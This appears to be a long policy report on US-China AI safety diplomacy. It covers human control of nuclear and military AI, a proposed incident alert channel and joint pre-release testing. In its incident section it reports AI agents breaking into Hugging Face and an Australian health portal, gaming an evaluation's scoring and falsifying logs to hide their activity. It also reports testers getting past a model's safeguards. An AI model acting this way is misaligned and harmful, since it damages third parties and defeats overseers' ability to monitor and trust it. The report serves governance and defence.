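People who favour the dialogue still disagree about how much it should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of methods in which neither side gives anything up in return for what the other does. Their best reason is that such an exchange involves no promises, so neither side has to trust the other to keep its part of a bargain. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Each side had its own reasons for the policy, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

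But each government may then do only what it would have done anyway. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state neglects safety because it fears that its rival will do the same. Such a state needs some assurance about its rival's behaviour, and a meeting about testing methods may provide very little.

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow part of their approach from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who speaks of "parallel" discussions and actions. In their account, each country adopts safety measures because it finds them worthwhile, whether or not the other does the same. This makes the measures durable. If China left the talks, American developers would still have reason to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. But parallel action works only for measures worth taking alone, which may well include testing before release. Slowing development while a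 rival continues is much harder to justify.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society is more concerned with preparing for emergencies. In a proposal that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he suggests a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines, meaning acts that neither should commit or allow. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, stolen models and use by third parties. In DigiChina, he says that Mythos has increased concern in both capitals, and he calls for guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on defence. The strongest argument for this is that a serious incident could happen long before technical meetings have built any trust.

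MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines are too much to expect from the next phase of talks. It is also hard to tell who has crossed one, particularly in a cyberattack, where the attacker can hide. Scientists have agreed on some red lines unofficially. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a track II series with participants from both countries, produced a statement in Beijing whose red lines included autonomous replication and the deception of regulators. This suggests that agreement on the wording is possible, but the scientists could not commit their governments to anything.

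Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further than the others. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants safety agreements that would probably limit Chinese AI development to some degree, in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The argument for mutual limits is that better testing guidance will not remove the danger if very capable models are dangerous in themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn the dialogue into an arms control negotiation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire's wording could also feed Chinese suspicions that safety talks are a way to contain China, because the limits on the American side sound smaller.

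Some of this disagreement is about timing. MacCarthy and Schonander say that red lines and release restrictions might enter the dialogue after gradual confidence-building. Yet in the same commentary they say the parties should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms, so it is unclear how far they think the dialogue should go.

The governments' September agreement falls somewhere between these proposals. They agreed on an incident channel, which is part of what Triolo wanted, but announced no red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander had already allowed for something close to such a channel, a commitment to contact the other side about urgent developments between meetings. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices also fits their model well. The Chinese post's call for a response when a side fails to report an incident does not fit it, because that call assumes each side has a duty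 to report.

### Keeping chips off the agenda

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep these export controls out of the safety dialogue. McGuire favours tighter controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible, and says that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander are more concerned with protecting the talks. They think members of Congress who want tough controls could support a safety dialogue more easily if they knew it would not become a way to loosen those controls. They also want the separation to protect China, so that the United States does not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

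The argument against separating the chip controls from the safety talks is that the Chinese government may see them as parts of one policy. On 4 December, Guo warned against creating a "technological iron curtain" through export controls, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should speak candidly about their models to a country that is trying to limit the computers those models run on. Chips are also among the most valuable things the United States could offer, so if American negotiators refuse to discuss them, they have less to trade for Chinese concessions.

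This is not much of a problem for the talks MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind, where nobody makes concessions, but it is a much bigger one for McGuire's proposal. China would have to accept limits on its AI development while the United States kept or tightened its limits on chips, and Beijing has little apparent reason to agree to that.

The separation held in an early test in Shenzhen. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met. Head Topics reported that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips, though the leaders may have discussed them in private.

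The way the talks are organised makes it harder to keep AI separate from trade. Bessent and He lead both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue, and the Chinese side places the dialogue within the trade consultation mechanism. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses, the two officials will have to manage a trade conflict while trying to keep the AI talks out of it.

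## Statements of shared limits: human control of nuclear weapons and military force

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a limit on AI in Lima in November 2024, before the United States and China agreed to a continuing dialogue on it. They affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement requires even less of a government than talks do, since no government has to explain how it tests models or send experts to a meeting, but its effects are harder to determine.

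### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published almost the same sentence in English in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

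The Chinese wording in Han and Yang's Xinhua report is slightly more ambiguous. It can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision or that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the weapons. The ministry's English translation matches the American wording, so the difference probably has no practical effect.

In the American readout, the leaders also stress the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout does not include this broader statement, but a longer account that the ministry published later that day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), does.

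Neither government's text defines human control or where a decision to use nuclear weapons begins. Before a leader gives an order, sensors detect an attack, someone or something judges whether it is real, and planners offer a list of responses. AI could do all of this while the leader still gives the order. The leaders also affirmed the need for human control without promising any specific action, and they set up no inspections.

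Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not part of the statement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November 2026 but agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The November 2026 understanding on military force is broader than the Lima sentence but much less well documented. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at some length.

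Bessent described the agreement in several ways that don't mean quite the same thing. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is Trump's preferred term for AI). He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

An AI-guided drone that picks its own target in a battle ordered by a general would break a rule that humans must take part in any military decision. It wouldn't break a rule that only requires them to take part in launching major operations, because the general launched this one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

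China's account of the summit does not confirm any of these versions. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi's call for human control of AI does not mention military decisions, and it appears only as his own view. The readout does record that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

The 2024 Chinese readout also left out a sentence on military AI, which the foreign ministry later confirmed, so the omission from the Shenzhen readout is weaker evidence than it may seem. But the ministry does not seem to have confirmed the Shenzhen understanding. Unless Chinese defence officials have done so separately, the claim rests on Bessent's account.

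On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He may have meant the understanding on military force or something else.

### Why these statements are easy to make

Both governments seem to have wanted humans in control of nuclear weapons well before Lima. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2023 a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Wu Qian, called for weapon systems that use AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*.

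Leaders also have a personal reason to agree, since letting software make the decision would take away their own power over their most dangerous weapons. The limit would be harder to accept for a state that feared an attack could kill its leaders before they responded, because automatic retaliation might look attractive. Neither president suggested in Lima that his country was in that position.

The two presidents don't seem to have given up anything they wanted to keep, and they disclosed nothing about their warning systems or launch procedures. A state that secretly planned to automate its launches could have made the same statement, so each side learned very little about the other.

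A low-risk statement can still take a long time to negotiate. The Lima agreement came after months of resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The United States and China are also selective about which statements they join. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, and that the Chinese delegation there promoted its own idea of "human-centered" military AI. Each government may prefer stating a principle in its own words to signing a text that many other countries have shaped.

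### Four minutes to approve a launch

A hypothetical example shows why the missing definitions matter. Suppose a country's satellites and radars send their data to an AI system, which discards what it classifies as noise and displays only the signals it classifies as threatening. One night it reports incoming missiles and recommends a response. The country's leader has four minutes to approve it.

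This counts as human control on a literal reading of the Lima sentence, because nothing launches until a person agrees. But the leader is judging the AI's account of the situation, and a four-minute deadline leaves no time to check what the AI discarded and little else to rely on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

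Figures about the system's accuracy could make this worse. Suppose the system examines 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and wrongly classifies one in 1,000 of them as an attack, producing one false alarm a year on average. If the chance of a real attack in any year is also one in 1,000, and the system never misses one, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A leader who knows only that the system is right 99.9% of the time could easily conclude that 99.9% of alarms are real. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely, so an alarm is more likely to be real, but nobody would know by how much.

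People have overruled such warnings before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He could do so because he had knowledge and evidence that did not come from the satellites. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

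A useful definition of human control would therefore have to cover what the person can see and what happens if nobody answers. If the missiles stay in place when the four minutes run out, a human has to decide to use them, whereas if they launch by default, the human has only a veto. A government could truthfully claim in either case that a person was involved.

The system in the example probably meets the wording of the Lima statement but not its purpose, because the leader has no independent evidence to weigh. The 2022 American wording comes closer to ruling the system out, since it also covers actions that inform a decision.

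An outsider would find it very hard to tell a good system from a bad one. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show how a screen in a command bunker presents a warning or what the software does when time runs out. Records of military exercises would help, for instance by showing how often officers reject the AI's advice. But a rival could also use them to learn how to trigger or avoid an alarm, so no government is likely to hand them over. Even an inspector who had examined the whole system could not rule out a software update the next day.

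The governments could still agree on better definitions without exposing any of this. For example, they could promise that silence never leads to a launch. That would be about as hard to verify as the Lima sentence, but a government could not satisfy it by having someone press a button. They could also write hypothetical cases and work through them together, which would not require either side to reveal secrets. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking.

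### Red lines for AI systems

The Lima and Shenzhen statements concern who makes military decisions. Scientists have also proposed red lines for what AI systems may do in any setting. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the track II series for Chinese and Western scientists.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the group's 2023 statement. The statement recommends setting red lines and requiring the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crosses them, along with all its copies. During training and before release, developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators that their systems will not cross these lines.

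In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed five such lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
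- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Governments would give up more under these limits than under the Lima sentence. A developer may well want its models to help improve their successors, and negotiators could argue for a long time over "unduly" and "substantially". However, a country's own regulator could test models for some of these abilities.

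Chinese guidance already addresses some of the same concerns. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 document in which a national standards committee tells providers to treat models with caution if they can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. That is a much weaker response than immediate shutdown. The signatories are also a fairly small group. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang all signed the dialogues' 2024 statement and have all worked on the International AI Safety Report.

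The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released in September 2025 during the annual high-level meetings of the UN General Assembly, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists. It left the exact list to the negotiators but offered examples, including a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI.

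By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an enforceable agreement among many countries. The UN's new scientific panel and yearly Dialogue have no power to make rules, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI. His "joint guardrails" with Xi come closest, but they involve only two countries and have no published content. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne, so they could still announce something before the deadline. A broad, enforceable agreement within a few weeks would be very surprising.

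### Whether unverifiable words do harm

A statement that nobody can verify might make a country careless. For example, American planners might take the Lima statement as proof that China would never automate a launch, and so spend less on monitoring Chinese command systems. If China automated its launches anyway, the United States would be worse off than if the presidents had never made the statement.

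Public pressure for stronger measures could also fade, because leaders can present a statement as a major achievement, as Bessent did, and move on. AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported in May 2026 that little further cooperation on AI had followed the 2024 agreement. The statement may have replaced harder work, though the change of American president and the rivalry over technology seem at least as likely to explain the delay.

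The harm such a statement could do depends on how much a government relies on it. In the formula for trust given earlier, the loss L stays close to zero as long as planners still prepare for a rival that breaks its word. Bessent, at least, still seems wary. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The main argument for such statements is that they give others a standard for judging a government's later conduct. China's defence ministry applied such a standard in March 2026, when a reporter asked about claims that the US Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The spokesperson, Jiang Bin, replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*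 (2026). This is only modest evidence that the Lima statement was useful, because the ministry had stated the same principle a year before Lima.

Such a standard also works only on conduct that others can see, for example through a published military doctrine, a budget request for an automatic launch system, or a leak. It may be more useful inside a government, where an officer who opposes such a system can cite the president's words.

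For either purpose, people need a text they can quote. Both governments published the Lima sentence, but the United States would apparently have no shared text to produce if China denied that Xi had agreed to Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding. The two governments could fix this by publishing one joint sentence, and each would give up almost nothing by doing so.

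## An alert line for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which the press often calls a hotline. This is a more practical step than a statement of principle. Both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words, so it is better established than the Shenzhen understanding on military force. But the published text is only one sentence long, and whether the channel would work depends mostly on details that neither government has announced.

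### What the governments agreed and what they left open

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that his team had suggested to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

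China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same wording. According to the fact sheet, the two countries "established" their AI dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel, so the channel did not exist yet.

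At least four questions about the line were still open. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither government had said who would staff the line or what would follow a warning, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also unclear whether a government that knew of an incident had to report it. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, which sounds more like an option than a duty.

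In October, The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* still described the procedure as a proposal by Bessent, on the assumption that Beijing would agree. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent spoke of a direct channel for alerts in his 10 November speech but did not say whether it was working. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though according to the Chinese readout both leaders promised closer cooperation on AI. Neither government appears to have published anything more about the channel by early December.

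The two militaries are also preparing a memorandum on crisis communication, which the Chinese ministry lists separately. The governments have not said which line they would use if, for example, a military drone malfunctioned because of its AI software.

### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

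In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents had done. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, and they seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

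If the target had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing could have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American computers. For a week after the attack ended, nobody in the United States could have told them it was an accident, and they might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. A working alert line would not have shortened that delay, because the developer did not yet know what its agents had done.

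The delay was much longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files on the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of the intrusion | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 |

OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for more than half of the 84 days. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it found out. If OpenAI had told the American government at once, a perfect alert line between Washington and Canberra could have shortened that second delay. The line could have helped earlier only if American officials had found the intrusion themselves.

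An alert line between governments works only if companies notice incidents and quickly tell their own government. Paul Triolo, whose crisis proposal came up in connection with the dialogue, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies may delay because they want to be sure of the facts or because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment. A law could reduce that fear by treating companies that report promptly more leniently than those that wait.

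OpenAI told Australia directly, and between friendly countries a call from the developer may well be the fastest route. Elsewhere, a government can help by vouching for the caller. An American developer probably has no contact at a Chinese power company, and a stranger who phones to say that his software is inside the network sounds like a fraudster.

Misuse of open-weight models is harder for developers to detect. When someone downloads such a model and runs it on their own computers, its developer has no logs to check. A Chinese company might never learn that criminals in a third country had used its model in an attack, and the Chinese government would then have nothing to report.

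### What earlier lines achieved

The best-known precedent is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent messages to a telegraph company's messenger and hoped he would not stop on the way. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following year. It carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate and think, and the leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967.

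The 1963 agreement provided a line but did not specify which events a government had to report. In the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each side could also ask the other about unexplained nuclear incidents. The arrangement the United States and China have announced for AI is closer to the 1963 agreement, and most of the matters it leaves open are ones the 1971 agreement covered.

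The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the closest model for civilian accidents. The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September. It requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith" if an accident could send significant radiation across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, add details as they become available, and keep a contact point open around the clock. The United States and China are both parties, so each has already accepted this kind of duty for nuclear accidents.

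Chernobyl is an imperfect comparison because neighbouring countries can detect radiation with their own instruments, so a government cannot keep a nuclear accident secret for long. They may never notice an AI agent that copies files and erases its traces, so the government responsible would be more tempted to say nothing.

The American experience with China is less encouraging. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the Chinese military did not answer American calls. The two countries added a direct line between their militaries in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, even though the equipment was in place.

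The same military line does seem to have helped in 2020. According to reports Ruhl describes, American defence officials learned that China feared a surprise attack and used the line to reassure it. He cautions that most such exchanges are secret, so the public record of successes and failures is probably incomplete, and that nobody can know what would have happened without them.

### Which incidents to report, and how soon

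Analysts who spoke to VOA gave different views on what would trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

The Australian case would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, since opening files does not shut anything down. Yet a government would surely want to know that a foreign agent had been reading non-public health files. If agents often stray into minor websites, however, staff using Triolo's threshold could receive so many notices that they stop reading them carefully.

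One compromise would be to report any unauthorised entry into a government system or critical infrastructure, but to report entry into other systems only if it causes serious harm or the operator cannot stop the agent. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. No government will give notice of an attack it ordered, so the line is mainly useful for accidents and attacks by criminals or other third parties.

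It is hard to decide when the deadline should start to run. If it runs from the time the agent breaks in, a company that has not noticed will miss it unintentionally. If it runs from the time the company finds out, a company that rarely checks its logs gets extra time. With a deadline of 24 hours after discovery, OpenAI could have complied in the Australian case and still left the portal's owner uninformed for more than six weeks.

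Developers would therefore also need a duty to look for intrusions by their agents. Suppose they had to review their agents' outside connections every day and report a serious intrusion to their own government within 24 hours, and that government had six hours to pass the report on. If the daily review caught the intrusion, the foreign government would hear within 54 hours (24 + 24 + 6), compared with 84 days in the Australian case. These time limits are only illustrative. An agent that falsifies logs could defeat a review that relied on those logs, so it would help to keep records on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

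### Who sends the warning, and who receives it

A warning about a dangerous intrusion could itself be part of an attack. A person or a capable AI agent trying to make a power company disconnect its equipment might forge a warning from a foreign government. The people at both ends of the line therefore need to agree in advance on how to authenticate messages, for instance with digital signatures and a call back to a number already on file.

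The American and Soviet governments encrypted messages on the Washington-Moscow link with single-use keys, on equipment that anyone could buy, so neither had to reveal its own secret codes. Operators also sent regular test messages to check that the link worked. Both practices would suit an AI line, and routine tests would also get staff at each end used to answering.

The people at each end of the line must be able to understand a technical report and reach the affected company at any hour. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. This seems better than leaving the task to the offices of Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the AI dialogue but also run the trade negotiations. An official negotiating tariffs has some reason to delay an embarrassing message until the negotiations are over.

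In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. For military AI in the physical world, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels.

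Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. That is fair but somewhat optimistic, because China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI line should at least be able to carry warnings while the review meetings are suspended.

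Follow-up could start small. The receiving side would confirm within an hour that the message had arrived, without having to say what it found. The sending side would give updates at fixed times until the agent was under control. A joint review could come weeks later, when the facts are clearer and both sides have had time to decide what they can safely discuss.

### A first message

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent that escapes its test environment and enters the network of a Chinese power company. The first message from Washington might read roughly as follows:

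> Preliminary notice, 14 March, 09:40 UTC. An AI agent run by an American developer entered the network of the power company named below at about 02:00 UTC today. The developer was testing the agent and did not intend it to leave the test environment. No government agency directed it. The developer shut the agent down at 08:15. We have no evidence that it changed any controls, but we cannot rule this out. The attached list gives the network addresses it used. We suggest that the company block these addresses, preserve its logs and check for new user accounts. A technical officer is available now on the agreed number. We will send an update by 15:40 UTC.

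The alert covers the minimum the recipient needs: what happened, where and when, whether it is still going on, what to do, and whom to ask. The sender also states how certain they are. The 1986 convention starts from a similarly short list and lets countries report the cause and likely course of the accident later, which is sensible because waiting for a full explanation would defeat the purpose of a warning.

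The message should leave out the model's parameters, its training methods and the design of the test, none of which would help the power company. It should also leave out the contents of any files the agent read, since repeating them would spread the damage.

The hardest decision is how much to say about the vulnerability that let the agent in. The Chinese company needs to fix it, but American power companies may be using the same vulnerable software. The first message can name the affected equipment and recommend disconnecting it from the internet. The technical officers can discuss the vulnerability itself once the software's maker has a patch ready, or sooner if the agent is still active.

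### False, revealing and ignored warnings

A warning can be wrong, or a government can send one in bad faith. How much this matters depends on how the recipient responds. Suppose that checking the logs costs the power company 1 unit and catching a real intrusion saves it 100. Checking is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true. If the company instead had to shut down part of the grid at a cost of 50, the chance would have to be above 50%. This reasoning, which is the same as in the earlier formula for trust, suggests that a government should first ask for cheap precautions and let the recipient decide whether to take drastic ones.

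The assurance that no government agency directed the agent is less useful, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. But the recipient can compare the notice with its own evidence. If the notice lists every address in the company's logs, that is some reason to believe the rest of it, but if half of them are missing, the sender is either poorly informed or hiding something.

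Warnings also reveal weaknesses. A rival that receives a notice learns that one of the sender's developers lost control of an agent, and roughly how capable that agent was. But the rival would often have learned some of this from its own network anyway, without the sender's explanation. The recipient reveals less than the sender, provided it only has to confirm receipt. Triolo told VOA that the line's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree, for example, to use a notice only to respond to the incident, though neither could check whether the other complied.

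Some proposals would reveal more than incident warnings would. Ruhl suggests that an agreement could also require advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. That might prevent some surprises, but a rival would learn how fast the other side was advancing. A government could reasonably accept incident warnings and still refuse to give this notice.

Even people who are wary of agreements with China tend to accept a crisis line. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes enforceable limits on AI but supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American development. It warns that talks could drift towards such limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, similarly warned against a drift towards "global governance" after the September summit, as Stan reported. A duty to report incidents would limit what a company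 may keep secret without restricting what it may build.

The objection with the strongest evidence is that China might not answer, as it didn't in 2001 and 2023. But both times the United States wanted to talk during a dispute in which China considered itself the injured party, and refusing was a way to show anger. If an alert warned of an intruder in a Chinese power company's network, the company would need that information, so Chinese officials would have a practical reason to read the alert even if they were angry about it. A written notice would also arrive even if nobody picked up the phone.

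The bigger danger may be that a government whose own developer has caused an incident stays silent and hopes that nobody notices, as the Soviet government apparently did at first after Chernobyl. A duty to warn would help a little, and the Chinese side has already raised the question of what should happen when a government fails to report. A right to ask, as in the 1971 agreement, may be more practical. A government that finds an unfamiliar agent in its networks could send its evidence over the alert line and request an explanation, which would at least prompt the other government to question its own companies.

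## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

Testing an AI model before its release may reveal a dangerous ability early, whereas an alert line is useful only after a system has escaped control or done damage. When government institutes from two countries test the same model under a shared plan, each can check the other's results. Allies have done this since 2024, and they soon found that institutes can run the same test on the same model and get clearly different scores. To find out why, they had to show each other their testing methods, which would be much harder for rivals.

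### The American and British tests of late 2024

Anthropic gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) temporary access to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October 2024. The institutes have since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute, respectively. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes "separate but complementary" tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

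OpenAI gave both institutes similar access to its o1 model before releasing it on 5 December. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes tested the same areas apart from safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with its cyber tests, and health and homeland security specialists helped with its biology tests.

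For the cyber tests, the American institute used 40 public challenges, and the British institute used 47, of which 32 were private. The British figures below cover only tasks suited to a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

| Model tested | Solved in the American test | Solved in the British test |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
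| o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 46%) |

For both models, the American and British results point in opposite directions, but the differences for Claude are tiny. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks against four. The American figures also differ by one task.

The institutes' results differ more for o1. It solved every American challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did, so it would have looked less impressive on a set with fewer cryptography tasks. The tested version of o1 also had trouble using software tools, and each institute adapted its own setup to help. The mix of tasks and the different setups could each explain part of the disagreement. A government with only one of these results would have had a misleadingly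 simple picture of the model.

The American institute tested biology with public multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. When Claude could use suitable software, it did better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. These questions did not test knowledge of biological weapons. The British institute published no biology findings for either model, though it may have shared some with the Americans privately.

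Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards. The American institute used publicly known methods, and the British institute used private ones as well. They warned that none of their results show whether a model is safe to release, partly because users with more time would probably find better techniques than the testers did. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. Neither of the institutes' summaries describes any changes the companies made in response.

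### Three exercises in testing the tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes use their joint exercises mainly to test whether they can agree on a model's score, rather than to find out how well the model performs.

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. Two of these were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges, but this mattered little for a trial run. The score for school mathematics is the percentage of correct answers, and the score for reading comprehension is an F1 score, which combines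 how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gave.

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

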